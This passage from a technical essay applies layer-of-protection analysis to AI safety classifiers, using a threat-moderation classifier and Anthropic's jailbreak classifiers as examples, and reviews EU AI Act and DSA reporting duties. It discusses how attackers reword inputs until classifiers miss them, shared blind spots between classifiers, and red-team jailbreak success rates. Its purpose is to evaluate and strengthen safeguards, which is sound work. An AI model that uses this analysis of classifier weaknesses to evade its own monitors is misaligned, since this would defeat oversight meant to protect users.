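
| Attribute | Requirement | Threats classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | It shares nothing important with the cause or with other credited layers | No, if the same reviewers also handle user reports |
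| Functionality | It detects the problem and acts in time | Yes in tested languages, if flagged posts stay hidden until a reviewer decides |
| Integrity | It reduces the risk by a known amount | Only just when fresh, and not on average |
| Reliability | It is in place when needed and does not act when not needed | In part, because it scores 99.9% of posts but 11 of 12 flags are wrong |
| Auditability | Staff can test it periodically | Yes, in languages with a test set |
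| Access security | Controls prevent unauthorised changes | Possible for the platform's own model, but not for a vendor's |
| Management of change | Staff review and document every change | The same |

Integrity is the clearest obstacle. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), the first two of whom were among the method's originators, insist that the failure probability must cover everything a layer needs in order to work. The fresh classifier's miss rate of exactly 10% would earn the minimum credit if considered alone, but it leaves out the layer's other possible failures.

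Their example is a relief valve with a manual valve in the same pipe. In data from several companies, the relief valve had a failure probability of 0.1% to 2%, but staff had wrongly left the manual valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, even when it was tagged to stay open. An industry guide therefore sets the failure probability of the two valves together at 10% until a site proves that it does better or installs something more reliable than tags. The setting that switched off Anthropic's classifiers for contractors had the same effect as closing the manual valve.

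For the threats platform, the layer includes the reviewers, whose wrong dismissals (5% of the threats they see) raise the miss rate to 14.5% even when the classifier is fresh. With the monthly tests and yearly re-evaluation described earlier, the classifier's own average miss rate is 13.4%, and the barrier's is:

1 − (0.866 × 0.95) ≈ 17.7%

That earns no credit. To bring the barrier's failure rate down to 10% with the same reviewers, the classifier would have to miss no more than about 5.3% of threats on average. Under the bell curves used earlier for the probe, a threshold low enough for that would wrongly flag about 2.3% of harmless posts, or 230,000 a day, and the review team can handle only 130,000. The draft standard's limit of 13% is also too loose to support an IPL claim.

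The platform might want credit for both the classifier and the report button, but they aren't independent because the same reviewers handle both queues. Under Bridges and colleagues' basic rule, a company can't use the same work group twice in one scenario. In slides on LOPA, HSE (2016) gives other demands on an operator's time as a reason to refuse credit. A separate team for user reports would solve this part of the problem.

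### How much does a second classifier add?

A platform could add a second classifier and send a post to reviewers if either one flags it. If each misses 10% of threats and their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. Now suppose that a share β of each classifier's misses comes from a cause that defeats both. If m is the miss rate of each, then:

share missed by both ≈ βm + [(1 − β)m]²

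With m at 10% and β at one fifth, this is 2% + 0.64%, or about 2.6%. The table shows how many of 10,000 threats per day get past every classifier. For three classifiers, it assumes the shared causes defeat all of them.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two classifiers | Three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 181 | 107 |
| 20% | 264 | 205 |
| 50% | 525 | 501 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

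If the classifiers share a fifth of their misses, adding a third prevents only about 59 more misses a day, because 200 threats a day get past however many classifiers the platform adds. LOPA is stricter still because it rounds failure probabilities up to a power of ten. Two classifiers with a joint failure probability of 2.6% are rated at 10%, so the pair gets the same credit as one classifier. This agrees with Primatech's rule that an analyst should credit only one of two layers that share a cause of failure.

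The second classifier can also add wrong flags. If the two flag different harmless posts, wrong flags rise to nearly 200,000 a day, again more than the reviewers can handle.

Two classifiers can share at least five causes of failure:

- **Training data.** Neither has seen a new piece of slang.
- **Backbone.** One update lowers the scores of both.
- **Policy text.** The written definition of a threat leaves out a type that the platform would want to catch.
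- **Labellers.** People who misread a dialect teach both classifiers the same mistake.
- **Vendor.** A single outage or silent update affects both.

Measuring how often two classifiers miss the same threats takes little extra work, because the platform can run both on the 1,000 labelled threats that the draft standard already requires in each language. About 10 threats should get past both if the misses are independent, and about 26 if a fifth of the misses have a common cause. But if the same people labelled the training data and the test threats, the test will not reveal the labelling mistakes that both classifiers learned.

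Anthropic's safeguards to stop its chatbot helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show why the number of classifiers can be misleading. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks the user's prompt and another that checks the chatbot's answer. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written description of what is harmful and what is allowed. A LOPA that credited them separately would have ranked the pair above any single classifier of similar quality.

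*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as they had with the pair. They found only two such weaknesses in the new system, so chance could explain the difference, but the result does not support counting the old pair as two layers.

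Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different classifiers scored the same jailbreak attempts. The scores of a probe and a separate language-model classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, and combining the probe with a language-model classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers. This suggests that using different types of model reduces the overlap in the attacks they miss. However, the correlation covers all scores, and a LOPA requires the rate at which both classifiers miss the same attack. The probe also learned from another Anthropic classifier's labels, so it could have inherited that classifier's mistakes.

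An analyst should also treat a cascade, in which one classifier decides what the next one sees, as a single layer. In Anthropic's final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more computing to run. This saves much computing, but the second classifier never sees anything the probe lets through. If the first stage misses 2% of threats and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the system misses 11.8%, more than the second stage would miss alone.

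### When the adversary chooses the demand

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies probabilities on the assumption that nobody causes an accident by deliberately looking for weak layers. That assumption fails when people keep rewording a threat until the classifier misses it.

Suppose each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one gets through is 65% after 10 attempts and 90% after 22. If the attacker must also get past a second, fully independent classifier with the same 10% miss rate, reaching 90% takes about 230 attempts. The second classifier is worth having because it requires roughly ten times as many attempts, but it does not reduce the number of successful attacks tenfold if the attacker is patient or can automate the rewording.

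This is the strongest argument against credit, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone. Someone who posts one angry threat and never checks what happened to it is much closer to the random demand that LOPA assumes. A platform could therefore make separate claims about unadapted threats and determined evasion, but it should not claim a fixed failure probability for determined evasion.

### Are a classifier's failures random or systematic?

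Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system needs a safety integrity level if its failure could hurt somebody and nothing else prevents the harm. The required level depends on the consequences of failure, regardless of the technology.

IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, recommends against AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe argue that this recommendation applies to AI that reconfigures a control system after a fault, not to AI that performs the main function. They propose treating the latter's errors as random failures and giving them part of the permitted failure probability.

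For SIL 1, the total is 0.1, the same as the minimum for an IPL. They allot 0.05 to hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm. In their example, the algorithm's share is split again:

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Here α is the chance of a dangerous misclassification, calculated from pessimistic estimates of how the data are distributed. The 2γ allows for the chance that even those estimates are too optimistic. This method would allow the threats classifier to miss at most 2.5% of threats, so the classifier would fail by a wide margin even when fresh.

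Nearly all of a classifier's failures are systematic in the sense described earlier. This description and Braband and Schäbe's can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the classifier responds the same way each time to a given text but the texts it receives vary. If those texts come from a stable population, the classifier's fixed weaknesses produce a steady miss rate that a tester can estimate. The estimate no longer applies once the population changes or people search for weaknesses.

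Braband and Schäbe's calculation depends on this stability. They assume that the data follow bell curves, but they call the example academic and say a real application would have to justify the assumption. Nobody has a comparable model of how people will word threats next year. Using a service record to support SIL 1 instead would take about 3 million hours (more than 340 years) without a failure, and the threats classifier misses about 42 threats an hour.

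### Arguments for giving credit

LOPA already gives credit to people, usually at a failure rate of one in ten, but the draft IEC figures rise to between 0.5 and 1 for people under stress. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. A classifier tested on 1,000 recent threats would have much better evidence behind it than many of these operators. It seems inconsistent to credit an untested person and refuse a tested classifier with the same failure rate, although Bridges and colleagues would refuse credit to the untested person too.

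The case for credit is better when the task is narrow. *Workflow for Safe-AI* (Veljanovska and Doran, 2025) uses a neural network to recognise shapes in an industrial setting, then checks its answer with a conventional algorithm. The algorithm traces the object's outline, measures the distance from the centre to the edge all the way round, and converts the measurements into a short string of characters, which it can compare with the strings of known shapes. The same image always gives the same string, and the software runs the edge-finding step twice to catch computing errors.

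An engineer can understand and test such a check without knowing how the neural network works. The paper gives no failure probability for the combined system, so it shows how one might earn credit but not how much. The approach is also of little use for threats, which have no outline to measure. A list of known threatening phrases would be an equally simple check, but it would catch few threats that the classifier misses.

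Braband and Schäbe also see a simple conventional system as a solution. It would check every dangerous decision, block the unsafe ones and have the required integrity level itself. The conventional system would then receive the credit. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig expect AI inside a safety function only in rare cases. Their *AI and Functional safety* (2024) shows a more elaborate design, adapted from the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). In this design, a supervisor compares the AI's outputs with a range known to be safe, restricts them where possible, and otherwise switches to a person or a simple backup that doesn't use AI.

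On the threats platform, the supervisor could withhold any post without a score and send all posts to a backup if the share of posts flagged suddenly fell. It couldn't detect an individual missed threat, because "harmless" is a normal output. A supervisor works best when the dangerous output looks different from the safe one, such as a command to exceed a speed limit.

### The state of the standards

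TR 5469 notes that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It sorts uses of AI into levels by their effect on safety. Level A1 covers AI that can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, including AI that reduces risk further but that the safety case doesn't depend on. The threats classifier would be at level A1 if the platform claimed credit for it and could be at level C if it did not.

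A technical report only gives information, but this one's successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification that will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover using AI within a safety function and using conventional functions to keep an AI system safe. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the series will include general considerations on how security threats affect safety, which matters for a barrier that people try to evade. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's listing, *Artificial intelligence*.

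Until requirements exist, a company has to make its own safety argument. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, acknowledges a gap in showing that AI meets conventional good practice and says that alternative safety arguments will have to fill it.

### What do Anthropic's published figures support?

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, this supports a claim that the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05% in that month. The test did not measure how many harmful requests the system missed.

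The evidence on misses comes mainly from red-teamers whom Anthropic asked to find a method for getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a method that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
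| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system has the best record, and in an estimated 1,736 hours of work nobody found a method that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. But red-teamers found only one vulnerability in the final system, which is very little data. If it had been as weak as the oldest system, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The 95% interval for the final system's vulnerability discovery rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 attempts.

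These figures don't give a failure probability for LOPA either. LOPA needs the share of harmful requests that get through, whereas one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts measures how hard the first success is to find. Most of those attempts were steps in a search, and a successful method can be used repeatedly, so the resulting rate of 0.000005 can't be compared with the SIL 4 requirement, even though it would be better than SIL 4 requires. The rate also depends on the attackers' skill. Experts outside the bounty programme found methods that worked on all the questions against the two-stage system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

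The closest figure to a miss rate comes from a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, in which roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe on an older model. Rounded up to a power of ten, that could support the minimum credit of 0.1 against people who reuse known methods. That credit would not cover long prompts, because the researchers cut every exchange to 20,000 tokens. They also warn that their counting method may understate the number of successful attacks. Anthropic also could not assume that the probe is independent of the chatbot's own refusals, because the probe reads the same model's activations. By November 2026 Anthropic considered its misuse classifiers inadequate for more capable models, so any credit would apply only to the model and hazard tested.

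### Using a classifier without LOPA credit

A safeguard can be valuable even if it gets no credit in LOPA. Kazarians and Busby point out that corrosion inspections mostly fail the IPL criteria, although they may protect a plant well enough. Companies then rely on expert judgement or a more detailed risk analysis. Bridges and colleagues likewise require an event tree or fault tree when layers are not independent.

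An event tree suits the threats platform because each step uses the probability of failure given what has already failed. Suppose users report 30% of all threats but only 15% of those the classifier misses, perhaps because coded threats are harder for users to recognise too. If the classifier misses 1,000 threats a day, the event tree gives 850 unreported threats, while a calculation that assumed independence would give 700.

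Reviewers would measure that 15% by finding the missed threats in a random sample of posts and counting those that users had reported. Even the sample of about a million posts described earlier would contain only about 100 missed threats, so the estimate could be off by about seven percentage points either way.

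## What do the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act require?

EU law may require a company to measure and report how well its classifier works, whether or not the company counts it as a protection layer. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines mainly by their use. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated moderation. Neither law sets a maximum miss rate, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements probably don't apply to most moderation models or chatbot guardrails.

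### Accuracy and robustness in the AI Act

The AI Act's main performance requirement is in Article 15 (the amended text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

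The consistency requirement matters most for a classifier that drifts. If the threats classifier were a high-risk system and its miss rate rose from 10% to 40%, the provider could not defend itself by showing that the declared figure was correct at launch. But the provider has a good deal of freedom to choose the metric. If it declared overall accuracy, the same increase in misses would lower the figure by only 0.03 percentage points.

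Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article gives backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. If a system keeps learning in service, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations. A classifier that retrains on its own predictions, as Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector did, runs this risk.

Article 15 also covers inputs designed to make a model err, which would include many reworded threats. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to such inputs. As with the malware rules in IEC 62443, a company could have these measures and still stop very few attacks.

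### Monitoring and incident reports

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after release. The provider must collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, and use the data to check whether the system still meets requirements such as those in Article 15. The technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan.

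Waiting for complaints would hardly count as active monitoring. However, the article doesn't require anyone to label a random sample of unflagged items, and without those labels the provider of a threats classifier would not know the classifier's miss rate.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights that the system directly or indirectly led to. They must report as soon as they establish a likely causal link, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

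The provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. A team that retrains a classifier hours after a missed threat should therefore keep the old model, its threshold and its logs, and report first if its investigation requires changing the live system.

Incident reporting under Article 73 of the AI Act begins only after somebody has suffered harm, although the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. Offshore operators record and repair a valve that sticks during a proof test even if no gas has leaked. A classifier's failure in its monthly test is not reportable under Article 73 unless it also led to one of the listed harms.

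### When does a change require a new assessment?

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Recital 128, examples include a change of operating system or software architecture that may affect compliance, and any change in the system's intended purpose.

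If a system continues to learn in service, changes to its performance don't count as substantial as long as the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting", which does not obviously cover a model that a team retrains by hand each month. The Act's definition of substantial modification is more lenient, because it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper on this question from the Brussels think tank CERRE, appeared in June 2026, when the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

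These rules apply only when someone changes the system or its purpose. If users adopt new slang and the miss rate doubles, the system has not changed and needs no new assessment. Only the provider's monitoring would reveal the problem.

### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act before most of these duties took effect. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

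Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the date as 2 August 2026. They probably have nothing to apply to yet, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. That gives a company a reason to put off redesigning an old classifier, even if drift has made a redesign necessary.

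The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. According to the Omnibus, this lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. It also means that providers of similar classifiers could collect data that cannot be compared.

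### Which safety classifiers do these duties reach?

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, law enforcement or the operation of critical infrastructure.

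The Omnibus defines a safety function as one intended "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety of persons or property". That describes the threats classifier well, but a social media platform is not one of the regulated products, and content moderation is not on the Annex III list. A neural network that screens ten million posts a day for threats of violence is therefore probably not high-risk, although one that detects leaks in a public gas supply could be. A different use could change the classification, since Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls. *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines with examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

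A guardrail can also come under the Act as part of a larger system. If a recruitment chatbot is high-risk, Article 15 applies to the whole chatbot, including the classifier that filters its answers. The classifier's vendor must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the chatbot's provider. The Omnibus adds fines for vendors that fail to do this. This agreement would be a natural place to ban silent updates.

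Chatbot developers have separate duties if their general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Under Article 55 of the Act, they must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the reporting duty to Article 73. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons would be one of the mitigations, so a developer has to consider whether it works, but Article 55 sets no miss rate or test interval. A gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the classifiers did not run for 11 months, would suggest poor mitigation, but it probably would not be a serious incident if no harm resulted.

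The AI Act comes closest to a performance requirement for guardrails in its new ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not market a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. The Omnibus lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. The provider must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

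A provider therefore needs evidence that its filter works, whether or not the system is high-risk. But the law doesn't define how low the likelihood must be, so a regulator and a provider could easily disagree about a filter that lets through one request in a thousand.

### What must platforms report under the DSA?

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires online services above a small size to report at least once a year on their automated moderation. The report must describe how and for what purposes they use it, give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, and list any safeguards. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must report twice a year and, under Article 42(2)(c), break the indicators down by each official language of the member states.

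The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules* (2025) explains that transparency reports were hard to compare because each company at first chose its own format. The Commission therefore adopted *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which prescribes templates. Companies had to collect data using the templates from 1 July 2025 and publish the first harmonised reports in early 2026.

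The templates include accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so a platform that fills in the templates properly must estimate how much its systems miss, which is an improvement on counting removals.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first harmonised reports from eight large platforms. The first three columns of figures below come from that study, with recall converted to a miss rate. The last is a calculation from them. If all three figures describe the same set of items, the share of those items that were violations must be:

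share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1/precision − 1)]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Miss rate | Implied share of violations among tested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 48% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 27% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 13% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 7% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 5% | Impossible |
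| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 6.2% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1.4% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 99.85% | About 1% |

X appears to miss far less than Facebook, but the two companies probably tested very different items. Violations made up three quarters of X's sample, which cannot be their share of everything people post there. X may have tested mostly posts that its system or users had already flagged, which would leave out most of the misses. Facebook's sample looks much more like ordinary traffic, so its higher miss rate may be more accurate.

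YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% is almost exactly what a system that flagged nothing would score on the same items. Its miss rate is so high that the company may have used an unusual definition of recall. (It reported a miss rate of only 0.04% for advertisements.)

Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures cannot all describe the same items. With 94% precision, wrong flags are at most 6% of all items, and with 95% recall, misses are at most 5%, so accuracy must be at least 89%. Snapchat may have measured the figures on different samples.

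### Languages and cross-checks

Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that LinkedIn reported figures for 22 languages and in another that it reported them by country.

Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content and used countries as a substitute. Country figures are a poor way to find a language in which a classifier performs poorly, because a figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, and posts in Arabic count towards whichever country their authors live in.

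The DSA also created a public database to which platforms send a record of each moderation decision. In principle, this gives outsiders a second count to check the reports against, much as the draft performance standard uses a separate count of posts. For actions Facebook took on its own initiative under its terms, the two counts differ by about 7%. But YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions on user content, while the database contains 170,000. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled none of their database records as fully automated. So an outsider can't reliably tell how many decisions a reported error rate covers.

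### Why overturned removals don't measure misses

The easiest error rate for a platform to calculate is the share of its removals that it reverses after users appeal. Suppose a platform removes 9,000 threats and, by mistake, 500 harmless posts. If users appeal 100 of the mistaken removals and win, the rate is 100 / 9,500, or about 1%. The true share of wrong removals is 500 / 9,500, or just over 5%. The appeal-based rate is lower because most of the affected users never appealed.

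This rate is based only on flagged posts, so it doesn't measure how many threats stayed up. A platform could improve it by raising the threshold and missing more threats. The rate is useful to people who worry about censorship, but a platform shouldn't present it as the accuracy of its moderation.

### What do the audits check?

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. An auditor must not have provided non-audit services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The fee cannot depend on the result. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends measures, and the platform has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry them out or why it won't.

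An auditor of the accuracy figures checks that the platform reported what the law requires, so a truthful report of a 48% miss rate would pass. The auditor has to go further with Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation. An auditor could ask for evidence that a threats classifier is effective, but there is no agreed miss rate to compare it with.

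Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms, and the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits are the "first point of entry" for assessing those systems under the AI Act.

### How do the laws compare with a performance standard?

The table compares the draft standard and test schedule for the threats classifier with what each law requires.

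| | Threats classifier | AI Act, high-risk systems | DSA, largest platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required level | At most 13% misses and 1.2% wrong flags | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider declares | None for the classifier, only "effective" mitigation |
| Owner | One named person with authority over the threshold | The provider as a company | The platform as a company, with a head of compliance |
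| Test interval | Daily, monthly and half-yearly, and after changes | Monitoring throughout the lifetime, with no set interval | No set tests, but reports every six months and yearly audits |
| Coverage | Named languages and formats, and known evasions | Whatever the provider's monitoring plan includes | Official EU languages |
| Independent verification | A verifier with access to internal systems | For most uses in Annex III, only the provider's own assessment | An auditor whom the platform pays |
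| Action on failure | Repeat the test or lower the threshold, and stop expansion | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | Respond to the auditor's recommendations |

Suppose that on 1 July a vendor's unannounced update raises the miss rate for Spanish threats from 10% to 40%. If users post 2,000 such threats a day, the platform misses an extra 600 each day. The daily check on stored posts should reveal this almost immediately. Under the DSA, the decline would first appear in a report early the following year, after about 110,000 extra misses, and only if the platform measured recall properly. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply. If the decline affected Arabic instead, the DSA report would not show it separately, because Arabic is not an official EU language.

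### The case for flexibility and the critics' reply

Regulators have good reasons not to write a single miss rate into law. A limit that suits emergency calls would make little sense for insults between gamers, and methods for measuring accuracy are still immature. Article 15 of the AI Act therefore directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The Omnibus also argues that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that common rules for implementation should exist only where strictly necessary. Article 8 of the DSA forbids any general obligation on platforms to monitor what users post. A legal maximum for missed threats would be hard to reconcile with that, since a platform could meet it only by screening nearly everything.

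Critics reply that flexible wording leaves companies and regulators unsure what compliance means. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. Trujillo and colleagues found that all eight platforms had trouble following the DSA's reporting instructions, even with common templates, and that some of the inconsistency came from different readings of the same obligation.

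The critics are more convincing on measurement than on the lack of a legal limit on failure rates. British offshore law doesn't set a failure rate for each valve either, but relies on independent verifiers to judge whether equipment is suitable. EU law could let each platform choose its own limit if it publishes that limit, explains how it drew its sample, and has an auditor relabel some of the items. This would not conflict with the ban on general monitoring, because it would apply only to classifiers that a platform has already chosen to use.

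Trujillo and colleagues also propose clearer definitions and automatic checks on reports before publication. One simple check could test whether accuracy is at least precision plus recall minus one, which must hold if all three figures describe the same items. It would have rejected Snapchat's figures before anyone tried to compare them with TikTok's.
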